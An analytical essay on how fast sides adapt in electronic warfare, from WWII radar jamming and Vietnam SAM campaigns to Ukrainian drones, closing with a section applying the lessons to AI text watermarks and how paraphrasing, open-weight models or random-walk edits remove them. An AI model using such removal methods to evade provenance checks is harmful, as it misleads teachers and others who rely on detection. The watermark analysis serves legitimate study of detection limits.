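B-52 losses may have fallen after the third night mainly because the defenders fired fewer missiles, rather than because the Americans adapted faster. By Nalty's figures, the defenders fired 567 missiles in the first three nights and destroyed nine B-52s, or one for every 63 missiles. In the remaining eight nights they fired 315 and destroyed six, or one for every 53. *Patterns and Predictability* attributes one of the later losses to a fighter, which would make the second figure 63 as well. Each missile was therefore about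 as dangerous at the end as at the beginning, but the number fired fell from 189 a night to 39.

These totals are small, and Werrell puts the missiles fired at 1,285 instead of 882, so they cannot show that the new tactics had no effect. Bomber losses per sortie roughly halved, from about 3% to 1.5%, but most of that improvement came as the North Vietnamese ran short of missiles. American mining of harbours and bombing of railways had made the missiles hard to replace, and a side that adapts quickly can still lose if it runs out of ammunition.

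### Ukraine: radio links, fibre optics and onboard guidance

Satellite navigation has been easier to jam than the Fan Song radar. Its signals travel about 20,000 km and are extremely weak when they arrive, while a jammer near the target may be only a few kilometres from the receiver. Here the weapon is on the sensing side, because it is trying to find its position, and the jammer is on the evading side.

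Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by satellite. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Congress in March 2024 that it hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. He said a new weapon performs at its peak for about two weeks. Patt was arguing for faster buying and updating of military software, and he did not say how many shells the percentages were based on. Even so, a fall that large is hard to explain without jamming.

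The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, so the drone needs one radio link for commands and another for pictures. Jamming either link can make the drone crash or miss. Both armies have responded by moving to unusual frequencies, and jammers have followed. The parts are cheap, and workshops near the front can fit a new transmitter without waiting for a manufacturer. Soldiers and makers usually say the cycle takes weeks or a few months, but these are impressions, not a count like Bomber Command's.

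In 2024 Russian forces began to use drones controlled through fibre-optic cable in large numbers, and Ukraine followed. Each drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, often for 10 km or more, that carries its commands and video. Because the drone doesn't use a radio link, jammers can't block its control, and receivers that warn soldiers by picking up a drone's video signal can't detect it.

Fibre-optic control has drawbacks. The spool adds weight, which leaves less for explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. These drones have no radio link to jam, so troops try to find them and physically stop them, using nets over roads, shotguns, interceptor drones and attacks on the pilots. Radio drones remained in use, so the contest over jamming continued as well. The move to fibre was a regime shift, but the lead it brought was short because both sides could buy the same cable.

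Onboard guidance is a further adaptation. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows it with the camera for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the link at that stage is too late to stop the attack. Defenders can still use smoke, camouflage or decoys, much as cloud protected aircraft better than noise jamming did when SA-2 crews tracked them optically.

### Reprogramming and machine learning

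Modern jammers and warning receivers rely on libraries of known signals, so when an opponent changes frequency or pulse pattern, technicians often only need to write and load a new entry. The slow steps are recording the unfamiliar signal, working out what it does, and testing a response. In 1967, ground crews set a jamming pod's frequency by hand before take-off, and the pilot could only turn it on or off.

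Machine learning could shorten the slow steps. In the early 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started programmes to build systems that would recognise an unfamiliar radar or radio link from its behaviour and work out, during the mission, how to jam it. Armed forces publish little about how such systems perform in combat, so there is no public record of missiles or losses to judge them by.

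A jammer that learns needs to know whether its last attempt worked, but it cannot see the radar operator's screen and can only observe what the radar does next. When the Air Force fired its first Shrike in Vietnam in April 1966, the missile disappeared into haze and the radar went quiet. The crew could not tell whether they had destroyed the radar or its operators had switched it off. A learning jammer would face the same ambiguity many times a second, and an opponent could make it worse by reacting as if useless jamming had worked.

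### What shortened the lag

The table gives approximate times for the better-documented responses. Each time runs from the first success or first clear use of the measure that prompted the response, so some lags may have been longer.

| Measure | Reply | What the reply needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2, July 1965 | First missile site destroyed with a Wild Weasel | Existing aircraft with new receivers | 5 months |
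| SA-2, July 1965 | Jamming pods as standard equipment | A redesigned pod, production and new formations | 18 months |
| Pods, early 1967 | Heavy losses from tracking the jamming and a changed frequency | Practice and adjustment | About 10 months |
| Changed frequency, November 1967 | Pods reset, formations widened | New settings and orders | Days or weeks |
| Attacks during the B-52s' turn, 18 December 1972 | Most bombers avoid the turn | A new flight plan | 3 days |
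| Excalibur shells in Ukraine | Hit rate falls to 6% | Adapted jamming | 6 weeks |

Once a problem was clear, forces could respond within days or weeks if they only had to use existing equipment in a new way, but new hardware took months, even when engineers already had a design. This difference favours software, because its behaviour can be changed without building anything new. It also explains why the North Vietnamese could keep up with a much richer opponent, since they adapted by changing when they transmitted, which radar did the tracking and where they put their launchers.

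The Air Force discovered its weaknesses through combat. It had known about the SA-2 for eight years and still had no working jamming pod for its fighters when the missile appeared in Vietnam. In December 1972 each night over Hanoi exposed faults that years of planning had missed. The opponent also learns from combat, as the loss of the B-52 in November shows, and each side benefits only if it examines the results. From March 1967 the Air Force Security Service, an intelligence organisation, sent out quick reports on how well the jamming had worked after each day's strikes. Its full analysis of the first night of Linebacker II took until 23 December. By then the Americans had lost eight more bombers, and planners had already changed the route.

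Local authority also affected how quickly units adapted. By the spring of 1967, F-4 squadrons without chaff dispensers were taping bundles of chaff inside the speed brakes, the panels that open to slow the aircraft, so that pilots could release it by braking. Technicians in Thailand rewired the jamming pods' controls so that the pods no longer drowned out the pilot's own warning receiver. B-52 crews, by contrast, flew routes planned by their headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska, which at first forbade them to dodge missiles on the bombing run. Headquarters lifted that ban during the second night of the December 1972 campaign, but the bombers followed essentially the same route for the first three nights.

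Central control also has advantages. A squadron knows whether its aircraft came back, but a central staff has to compare many raids to work out whether jamming pods, the weather or a shortage of missiles was responsible. The Soviet military also studied the North Vietnamese experience up to 1967. An article in CIA's *Military Thought (USSR)* (1973), part of a series based on a secret Soviet journal, recommended more centralised and more automated control of missile units. This would help battalions avoid firing at the same aircraft, but a crew that had just noticed a new kind of jamming would still need the freedom to change its own settings first and report afterwards.

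## What each side knew about the other

How quickly one side can counter the other's new technology depends partly on when it learns that the technology exists. Bomber Command countered Germany's SN-2 radar within days of capturing a set, but before that, British intelligence had been unaware of the radar for about six months while most German night fighters carried it.

To counter a device, a side needs to know how it works. To protect its own measures, it needs to know whether the opponent has noticed them, and it needs to know whether they are having any effect before it can decide whether to keep using them. A side can know one of these things without knowing the others, and some of the worst misjudgements of the war came from assuming that knowing one meant knowing the rest.

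### What captured equipment revealed

In early February 1943, days after the first raid with H2S radar, a British Stirling bomber crashed near Rotterdam with a set on board. The set used a wavelength of about 10 cm, and German research on such radars had barely begun. Göring, head of the German air force, said he had hoped that "even if we were behind we could be in the same race".

German engineers rebuilt the set and developed receivers that could pick up its transmissions. One of these, Naxos, entered service in night fighters in November 1943 and could detect H2S from up to 60 miles away, according to O'Dell. Ground stations had similar receivers, and at least once they tracked a bomber stream when it was only 40 miles from the British coast. The Pathfinders, who marked targets for the other crews, had received H2S first, so a fighter that homed on the signal was likely to find the front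 of the stream. The crash therefore gave the Germans a new way to track bombers that worked even when Window had spoiled their radars.

The British had already learned a good deal about Lichtenstein, the first German night-fighter radar, by listening, so they learned less about it from captured equipment. In July 1942 the Air Ministry reported that German crews were using something called Emil-Emil. Balloons to Drones, an air-power website, notes that the ministry knew Emil-Emil helped with interceptions but not whether it used radar or infrared. Later that year the RAF sent a Wellington full of receivers to accompany a raid. Its crew picked up faint signals at 490 MHz, which grew stronger until a German night fighter attacked. The crew had to ditch off the English coast, but they had connected the signal with the fighters.

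The British could work out from the Lichtenstein radar's frequency roughly which foil strips would affect it before they had seen a set. On 9 May 1943, 11 weeks before the Hamburg raid, a German crew defected to Scotland in a Ju 88 that carried Lichtenstein. British engineers confirmed that the strips meant for Würzburg would work against it too.

British fighters could also home on Lichtenstein's transmissions with a receiver called Serrate, but they shot down few of the aircraft they detected. Martin Streetly, in a paper for the Royal Air Force Historical Society, gives figures for one squadron between June and early September 1943. Its crews recorded 1,180 contacts and pursued 490 of them. They picked up 108 of these aircraft on their own radar, saw 33, and claimed to have destroyed 13. In all of July 1944 the same squadron recorded only seven contacts, because SN-2 used a different frequency.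 The drop was a clue that the Germans had changed their radar, though it could also have meant that fewer fighters were flying.

The British got the explanation on 13 July 1944, when an inexperienced German crew flew in the opposite direction to the one they intended and landed at Woodbridge in Suffolk. British engineers soon found the frequency of the aircraft's SN-2 radar. Bomber Command already had foil strips long enough to work against it, because it had used them to confuse coastal radars on D-Day. Without that foil, the reply might have taken closer to the three months that 100 Group's SN-2 jammer took.

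### Signals that gave their users away

The aircraft at Woodbridge also carried Flensburg, a receiver the British had not known about either. It detected Monica, the tail-warning radar in British bombers. In trials with Lancasters, Flensburg picked up Monica from as far as 130 miles away. Harris ordered crews to remove Monica from every bomber and restricted their use of H2S and identification transmitters.

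The historian Alfred Price told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that Monica had done more harm as a homing beacon than good as a warning. This is plausible, but the trials measured how far away Flensburg could detect Monica, not how many bombers the Germans had found by using Flensburg. British night fighters kept Monica because their crews wanted to meet the enemy. When it showed an aircraft behind them, they let the aircraft come within 5,000 feet, then turned a full circle to get behind it.

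The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how scientists at Bomber Command advised on new equipment. They could not calculate the benefit of jamming a particular German radar, because they did not know how much the Germans relied on it. They knew that German fighters might use the jamming to find the bomber, but they could not tell whether this would happen. Commanders had to decide by discussion and judgement.

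The Germans had a similar problem with the transmitters that identified their aircraft to their own side. A British device called Perfectos sent out the signal that made these sets reply automatically, and British fighters used the replies to locate the German aircraft. The Germans responded by switching the sets off, but then their controllers could no longer pick out their own fighters among the bombers, and German gunners sometimes shot those fighters down.

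### The decision to use chaff first

Both countries held back chaff for fear that the other would copy it, and in Britain the argument over using it lasted 15 months. The Chiefs of Staff authorised chaff, code-named Window, in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that the Germans could use the same strips against British radar, and ministers and commanders postponed the plan in May. In November Bomber Command's own representative did not press for it. Harris firmly backed it in April 1943, and on 15 July Churchill overruled the last major objection, from Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence. Harris later wrote that he had always pressed for Window, but his biographer Henry Probert found no sign of this in his files before April 1943.

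Bomber Command was losing aircraft throughout the delay, but using Window earlier would also have ended its advantage earlier, since that advantage was going to be temporary whenever it came. If Window cut losses from 5% to 2% for six weeks, a force that flew 2,000 sorties in that time would save 60 aircraft, and one that flew 5,000 would save 150. Bomber Command had 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942 and 978 in July 1943, so it had much more to gain by the time it used Window.

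Waiting also gave the British time to prepare for retaliation. Fighter Command had opposed Window until it saw evidence that a new airborne radar could distinguish aircraft from foil. Germany had sent most of its bombers to the Eastern Front in June 1941, which limited what it could gain by copying Window. German bombers did later drop their own version (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*).

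These benefits depended on Germany not using chaff first and not preparing for it. The British could not be sure of either, but Göring hindered Germany's preparations. When he saw the results of German chaff experiments in 1942, he was so alarmed that he banned further work, including on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. He also had little interest in the technology.

Both countries kept the secret, but only Britain used the time to protect its radars. After Hamburg, the Germans produced two modifications, Würzlaus and Nürnberg, to help Würzburg operators tell aircraft from foil. They could probably have had something similar ready if Göring had let engineers continue their work in 1942. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and atomic weapons, likewise finds that excessive secrecy sometimes slowed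 development. Göring's ban is an extreme case, because it kept the secret from the engineers who would need to develop a defence against the foil.

### Oboe and reserved modes

A side can also mislead its opponent about whether a countermeasure has succeeded. Oboe was a British system in which two ground stations measured their distance from an aircraft, kept it on course and told its crew when to drop their bombs. A pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so Bomber Command used Oboe mainly for Pathfinders. The Air Ministry history calls it the most accurate bombing method of the war.

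German attempts to jam Oboe had little success until January 1944, when the Germans shot down a Mosquito carrying it. Within a week they were jamming it from the ground. O'Dell reports that Oboe's hit rate fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British had expected this and had two new versions ready on much shorter wavelengths. They introduced these but kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which the Germans went on jamming for more than six months.

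The decoy worked because the Germans could hear the old Oboe signal and knew they were jamming it, but couldn't easily tell whether the jamming affected the bombing. They could see where the bombs fell, but crews had other navigation aids and accuracy varied with the weather and the target, so it would have taken many raids to notice that the jamming was no longer making much difference.

Armed forces still keep wartime reserve modes, which are frequencies, pulse patterns or ways of operating that they avoid in peacetime so that opponents cannot record them and prepare a countermeasure. As with Window, their value depends on surprise and declines after the first use. Operators also get little practice with a mode they rarely use, and may discover its faults only in a war. The new versions of Oboe mostly avoided this problem because Oboe's crews and ground stations were practising on almost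 every raid.

### The beams of 1940

Knickebein and X-Gerät, the radio beams that guided German bombers in 1940, show how badly a side can misjudge its own success. The bomber crews were the sensing side, because they navigated by receiving the beams.

Knickebein used two beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. Where they overlapped, the pilot heard a steady note. This lane was 0.3 degrees wide, or about a mile across at 200 miles. The pilot followed it until it crossed a second lane from another transmitter, which marked where to drop the bombs. The crew needed no special equipment because they could use their bad-weather landing receiver.

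An RAF aircraft detected signals from Knickebein, the German radio beam system, in June 1940. The first British jammers transmitted about 150 W and were modified hospital machines, built to heat patients' tissue with radio waves. Aspirin, a purpose-built jammer, then broadcast dashes on Knickebein's frequencies at 500 W. A pilot approaching from the dash side would still hear dashes in the lane where the tone should have been steady, and a pilot on the other side would hear a muddle of dots and dashes. The official British explanation is that Aspirin disrupted the beams so thoroughly that the Germans soon gave them up.

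Price found that crews had mostly stopped using Knickebein for another reason. German airmen told him they could usually hear it through the jamming. The power figures make this believable. Knickebein and Aspirin both transmitted 500 W, but Knickebein's aerial, 315 feet wide and 100 feet high, concentrated the power in a beam, while Aspirin radiated in every direction. An ideal aerial of that size would have a gain of about 400 at Knickebein's frequencies. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a gain of 400 offsets 20 times the distance, and a beam from 200 miles away would be about as strong as an Aspirin 10 miles away. The beam would have weakened further near the horizon, so Aspirin's real reach was probably greater, but each one could still cover only part of a bomber's route.

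Aspirin's jamming showed the German crews that the British knew where the beams were. The crews feared that night fighters would patrol along them, and most refused to follow the beams over Britain. The RAF had tried such patrols a few times without success. Aspirin therefore worked mainly by revealing what the British knew. If the British had found the beams but not jammed them, the crews would probably have gone on using them. Price spoke to only a small number of survivors, long after the war, so nobody can say exactly how many crews refused.

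X-Gerät was more complicated and more accurate. The bomber followed one beam towards the target and crossed three others on the way. A clock measured the time between the last two crossings to find the aircraft's ground speed, then released the bombs automatically. Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it, and its crews dropped incendiary bombs to mark targets for the rest of the force.

On the night of 14–15 November 1940, 13 aircraft from Kampfgruppe 100 led the attack on Coventry, which killed more than 500 people. A British jammer called Bromide stood on their approach route. It was probably transmitting on the right radio frequency, but its Morse note had the same 1,500 Hz pitch as Knickebein's. X-Gerät used 2,000 Hz, so filters in the German receivers could separate its signal from the jamming. British intelligence officers discovered the error by examining a captured receiver, and engineers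 corrected the jammers. Kampfgruppe 100 led more raids over the following months, but none caused such concentrated destruction. The British concluded that the corrected jamming had worked.

Hubert Langerfeld, the officer who had set up the beams, later explained to Price why the unit's radio operators remembered no jamming. The Germans had expected jamming, so they switched on false beams well before each attack and made a show of tuning them. They usually turned on the real beams only a few minutes before the first bombers reached the target. Britain's jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, eventually discovered this, but the raid reports of Kampfgruppe 100 record effective jamming only four times, in December 1940, March 1941 and twice in May 1941. The British had learned how X-Gerät worked from a captured receiver, but they could not tell from it that they were jamming the wrong beams.

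Coventry had also been an unusually easy target. The sky was clear and the moon was full, and the city had many old timbered buildings and weak gun defences. Some of the German airmen who followed Kampfgruppe 100 that night doubted they had needed its fires to find the city. Later raids took place in worse conditions, so most of them would have been less destructive even if the British had left the jammers unchanged.

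The British had overestimated X-Gerät's accuracy from the start. They had decoded messages that gave the beam directions to within five seconds of arc, which is less than 13 feet at 100 miles. But that figure described how precisely the Germans aimed the beams, not how accurately they bombed. At the Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar, Walter Blanchard, who had surveyed for North Sea oil in the 1970s, said that British and French maps disagreed about positions by around 150 metres. A beam from France could therefore point exactly where the Germans intended and still miss the target by that much.

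### Judging a measure by what did not happen

The British assumed that accurate raids would have continued if they had not corrected the jammers. The absence of a bad outcome is good evidence that a measure worked only if that outcome was likely without the measure.

Inaccurate raids can be weak evidence that jamming works. Suppose 80% of raids are inaccurate without effective jamming, and 95% are inaccurate with it. If an analyst starts at even odds that the jamming works, one inaccurate raid multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. After five inaccurate raids in a row, the probability that it works is about 70%. An accurate sixth raid would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, and lower the probability to about 37%. The analyst therefore learns more from one accurate raid than from five inaccurate ones. This calculation assumes the raids are independent. If a run of bad weather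 affected several of them, their inaccuracy would be even weaker evidence.

According to the Government of Canada history, Bomber Command's researchers had just judged the German defences to be in a state of "hopeless confusion and impotence" when 28 crews failed to return from Bochum in November 1944. Headquarters could dismiss the losses as a lucky hit. They did not prove the judgement wrong, but they were better evidence about the defences than several quiet nights.

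A side can also believe in enemy jamming that does not exist. By late summer 1944, interference on some British night-fighter radars had become so bad that the RAF was convinced the Germans were jamming them. 100 Group retuned all of these sets to another frequency, but this made no difference because there was no German jamming. Window was known to interfere badly with this type of radar, so the British may have been jamming themselves. 100 Group also sent bombers to jam the V-2 rocket's radio control, and lost some of them before learning that the rocket was not radio-controlled.

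According to the Air Ministry history, Bomber Command's scientists judged a countermeasure mainly by comparing operations before and after its introduction and by looking for changes in German tactics and equipment. For example, more damage from guns but fewer attacks by fighters would suggest that a measure had affected one part of the defences and not the other. Crews also reported where along the route fighters had attacked. These details could narrow the explanations, but the X-Gerät case shows that a comparison can mislead when the first raid was exceptional.

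The best evidence that a measure was working came from things the Germans would have been unlikely to say or do otherwise. One night a British Fortress bomber missed an order cancelling a raid and continued to the Ruhr alone, dropping Window and jamming. German radio messages indicated that the defenders thought they were facing 50 aircraft. Bomber Command had suspended Tinsel on Window's first night because a side that jams everything cannot overhear whether the jamming is working.

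The D-Day deceptions also left a written record. Six Stirling bombers flew overlapping circuits off Boulogne, dropping Window every five seconds and moving the pattern forward a mile every seven minutes. On German radar this looked like a fleet approaching at about 8½ knots. Price found that the Germans had issued an invasion alert for the area, and that a message at 10.15 the next morning still described reports of ships there as unconfirmed. The message shows that the deception created a false belief, but it doesn't show how many soldiers were kept away from Normandy as a result.

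Evidence from the other side after a war can fill some of the gaps. Price based his conclusions about American jamming partly on Allied interrogations of German and Japanese officers and engineers. Gerhard Heilig, a wartime jamming operator who later translated German combat reports, found that from late summer 1944 night-fighter crews often did not bother to switch on their radar because they expected to see nothing. The crews' own accounts are stronger evidence of the effect of jamming than a quiet night over Germany. But memories fade, and a defeated airman might blame the enemy's equipment instead of his own mistakes.

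### The Post Mortem trials

The Allied armies had bypassed the German air-defence network in Denmark and Schleswig-Holstein, so its radars and experienced operators were still in place in the summer of 1945. Between 25 June and 5 July, Bomber Command flew a series of simulated raids, called Post Mortem, against the network while RAF observers watched the German operators at their screens. *The Battle of the Radar Nets over Western Europe*, an online discussion that draws on the British files, lists 39 radar stations of seven types.

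The planners introduced the countermeasures step by step. On the first day, 221 Lancasters flew one raid without chaff or jamming, and 210 flew another with chaff. Four days later, 24 aircraft dropped chaff to imitate a full-sized raid. On 1 July a line of aircraft jammed the early-warning radars to help both the real raid and the imitation one. The final exercise used more than 300 aircraft, with full jamming and two decoy forces alongside the main one. Nobody on the ground knew beforehand which force was real.

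This was a much better test than comparing losses from month to month, because the Germans had the same radars and operators throughout, and neither the Allied advance nor fuel shortages could explain differences between exercises. The comparisons were still imperfect, since the weather could vary and the operators could learn from one raid to the next.

O'Dell reports that the operators overcame the jamming of their early-warning radars but could not follow the bombers. One operator said he would have needed to be a "clairvoyant" to do his job. In the most elaborate exercise, the operators completely lost the main force, which carried out its mock attack and recrossed the Danish coast undetected. They also failed to tell decoys from real raids, for example by mistaking chaff for 150 bombers and by reporting chaff where there was none.

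O'Dell relies heavily on these results in arguing that electronic warfare did most to defeat the night defences. They show that electronic warfare alone could have blinded an intact radar network. But if several causes could each produce a result, testing one of them does not show which contributed most in practice.

The trials also could not measure how many bombers the Germans would have found or shot down, because for safety the aircraft flew by day and no night fighters took part. Confusing the German radar picture did not always protect the bombers. On the night of 20–21 March 1945, jamming led a German controller to think that two British forces heading for an oil refinery at Böhlen had about 30 aircraft each. After they crossed the Rhine, observers on the ground could tell from the engine noise that one force was far larger. A decoy attack on Kassel still delayed the fighters for nearly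 half an hour.

The German operators in Post Mortem had already lost the war and may not have tried as hard as before. They also had to use their existing equipment and had no time to develop countermeasures, and tests of AI monitors can have the same limit. Some of their stations had the jamming-resistant Jagdschloss radar, which was evidently not enough to rescue the others. However, Post Mortem lasted only 11 days, while the Germans had needed weeks to reorganise after Hamburg and months to put SN-2 in most of their fighters.

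## Watermarks as signals sent through interference

The German operators in the Post Mortem trials had to find aircraft without any help from the crews. A developer who watermarks AI output has an easier task, because the developer designs both the signal and the receiver. Radio engineers worked for decades on designing signals and receivers together, and one of their methods, spread spectrum, led directly to digital watermarks.

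### From radio links to images

An ordinary radio link uses little more bandwidth than its message needs, so a jammer that finds the right frequency can put all its power there. A spread-spectrum link uses far more bandwidth. In one form, the sender and receiver share a secret sequence of, say, 1,000 steps, each either +1 or −1. The sender transmits the sequence unchanged for a one and with every sign reversed for a zero. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same sequence, step by step, and adds up the results. The sender's steps then all have the same sign and accumulate, while noise and jamming mostly cancel out.

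Suppose each step has a strength of 0.2 and the background noise a typical strength of 1. No single step stands out, but 1,000 of them add up to 200, while the noise adds up to only about √1000, or 32. A jammer that doesn't know the sequence would need 1,000 times the signal's power to produce interference of 200. A jammer that knew the sequence could cancel the signal by sending the opposite sequence at equal power. The agile radars of the 1960s gained a similar advantage by using unpredictable frequencies instead of secret signs.

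Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1997), in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia*, applied this method to images. Software can describe an image as a sum of wave patterns of different widths and strengths. They slightly changed the strength of each of the 1,000 strongest patterns, from *v* to *v*(1 + 0.1*x*), where *x* was a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The list of 1,000 values of *x* served as the key.

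To check a suspect copy, the owner subtracts the original image, recovers a list of numbers *y*, and calculates Σ*xy* / √Σ*y*². A picture without this mark scores 0, give or take 1. An untouched marked copy scores about √1000, or 32. If processing added noise with nine times the power of the mark, the score would still be about 10. Cox and colleagues chose the strongest patterns to carry the mark because erasing them also ruins the picture. The drawback is that the owner needs the original image.

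### A secret list for every word

A text watermark doesn't require the original. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple version. Before each word, the software combines the previous word with a secret key to produce a random-looking number. It uses that number to mark a share *γ* of the model's vocabulary, often half. It then raises the model's score for every marked word by a fixed amount and lets the model choose as usual. Because the previous word keeps changing, so does the list of marked words, and a reader sees no pattern. (Models actually choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

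Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many words of a text were on them. If a text has *T* words, of which *G* are marked, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The numerator is the number of marked words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With *γ* = 0.5, a 200-word text should contain about 100 marked words by chance, give or take seven. If 140 words (70%) are marked, *z* is 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which text without a watermark would exceed only about three times in 100,000.

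If editing then cuts the marked share to 60%, *z* falls to 2.8, below the threshold. At that share, it takes 800 words to get back to 5.7, but a teacher checking a 200-word answer can't get more text. Halving the excess over chance quadruples the text the detector needs, just as doubling a radar's burn-through range quadruples the power it needs.

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. If the software raises each marked word's score by 2, it multiplies that word's odds against any unmarked word by e², or about 7.4. Marked words that together had a 50% chance now have 88%. But if one unmarked word had a 99% chance, it keeps at least 93%. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whether or not "Obama" is marked. In a test with 200-token passages from a small 2022 model, an average of about 160 tokens per passage were marked, and the detector caught 98.4% of the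 passages at the threshold of 4. Most of those it missed were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised.

Scattered edits remove the mark inefficiently. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an editor replaces 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 marked tokens. Each replacement can unmark two tokens, the new one and the one after it, whose list depends on the new one. An editor who knew the lists could therefore unmark 400 tokens, and *z* would still be 6.3. Without the lists, about half of those 400 would still be marked by chance, leaving *z* at about 19.

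*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes making the list depend on several preceding words instead of one. This makes the lists harder to work out from samples, since outsiders can collect thousands of examples of what follows "the" but few of what follows any particular run of four words. But it also makes the mark more fragile, because a word counts properly only if all the words its list depends on survive. If an editor randomly replaces one word in five in the 200-word text with 70% marked, *z* falls from 5.7 to about 3.6 when each list depends on one word, and to about 1.9 when each depends on four.

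### SynthID-Text

The most widely used text watermark is Google's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It draws several candidates for the next word from the model's own probabilities and holds a knockout tournament among them, rather than raising the scores of marked words. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, some of which may be the same word. The key and the four preceding tokens determine a random-looking 0 or 1 for each word in each round. In each pair, the candidate with the 1 advances, and ties are broken at random. The final winner becomes the next word. The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for a finished text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

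The signal comes from rounds in which the two candidates are different words. In those rounds, at least one candidate has a 1 three times in four, so the winner's average is 0.75. If both candidates are the same word, the average stays at 0.5. When two words are equally likely, the model draws different ones half the time, and the average is 0.625. When the model is almost certain of the next word, both candidates are usually the same, so the average stays close to 0.5.

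With this design, each word appears as often as it would without the watermark, averaged over all possible keys. Google tested this on about 20 million responses to Gemini users, half from a watermarked model and half from an unwatermarked one. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within chance. On a smaller model, the tournament slowed text generation by 0.57%. Google then put the watermark into Gemini.

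The live test is good evidence that users don't notice the mark, though most users probably never rate a response. It did not measure how often the detector finds the mark after someone tries to remove it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the mark.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether better engineering could ever fix that weakness. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. It proves that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark exists, even if the key stays secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the developer uses.

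The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether one output answers the prompt at least as well as another. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can reach the whole range of good responses.

The proof assumes a low false-alarm rate, since a useful detector must rarely flag text that its model did not write. For any prompt, marked responses can therefore make up only a tiny share of the good ones. The attacker starts with a marked response and keeps making small changes, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is a random good response that no longer depends on the original. If the detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, that response has about a 99% chance of passing as unmarked.

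Zhang and colleagues also tried this on three text watermarks. The average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for one and from 8.2 to 1.5 for another. An AI judge preferred the original texts by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. But that average covers only successful attacks, so the loss in quality across all attempts could have been larger.

The second assumption fails for prompts with a single correct answer, because there are no good alternatives to reach, but a watermark can't work on those prompts either, since it needs a choice of good responses. The first assumption has probably become easier to satisfy since 2023, because it requires the attacker to have a competent judge of text, and AI models have become much better at judging text.

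The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which survive a limited set of changes such as copying, cropping or replacing some words. These can keep AI text out of training data, or catch people who paste a response without altering it. The attack could also take a large number of steps in practice. And although the attacker ends up with a response of equal quality, its meaning may differ from the original. That may not matter to a student who would accept any essay that gets the same grade, but it matters to someone forging a letter that has to contain particular claims.

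### Where the radio comparison breaks down

The key helps the side detecting the watermark much as it helps the receiver in spread-spectrum radio. Someone without the key can't tell which words carry the watermark, so they have to change many that don't. If editing were the only countermeasure, a longer text would restore the signal, just as a longer sequence restores a radio message.

A jammer can only add energy to what the sender transmits. The original signal still reaches the receiver, which can recover it from the interference by listening for longer. A person who rewrites a watermarked text replaces the signal, and if every word is new, no mark remains to detect, however long the text is. In a radio link, the sender and receiver also both want the message to arrive, and the jammer is outside the link, but a watermark depends on the user to carry it, and the user may want to remove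 it.

Although changing frequency often helped radar, changing a watermark's key often would not help much. Another model can thoroughly rewrite the text in seconds, and such a rewrite works against every key.

The evading side can also use a model without a watermark. Text watermarks are usually added by the software that picks each word, not by the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues recognise that this makes watermarking hard to enforce. The nearest radio equivalent is a transmitter that stays silent, which even a better receiver cannot detect.

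If most large providers mark their text, a user who has one provider's model rewrite another's may only exchange one mark for another. To find the new mark, a checker would have to test for every provider's key, which raises the false-alarm rate. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, together they would flag about 18%. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector would have to raise its threshold from about 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations, and would need about twice as much text to reach it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that providers use separate schemes and keys and have no shared way to check a text.

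Secrecy still helps the sensing side in one respect. Someone trying to remove a watermark without access to the detector cannot easily tell whether it has worked, because the text looks the same to a reader either way. The Germans had a similar problem when they went on jamming the obsolete Oboe signal. If the detector were public, that person could keep editing until the text passed. However, keeping it closed means that people it wrongly flags must depend on the provider that made it.

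It is hard for outsiders even to establish that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked Claude models thousands of times to write a number and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. A keyed watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which its developer, Anthropic, had said was marked. In a redesigned test, the share of Fable's choices that went to one fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points in two unmarked Claude models. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

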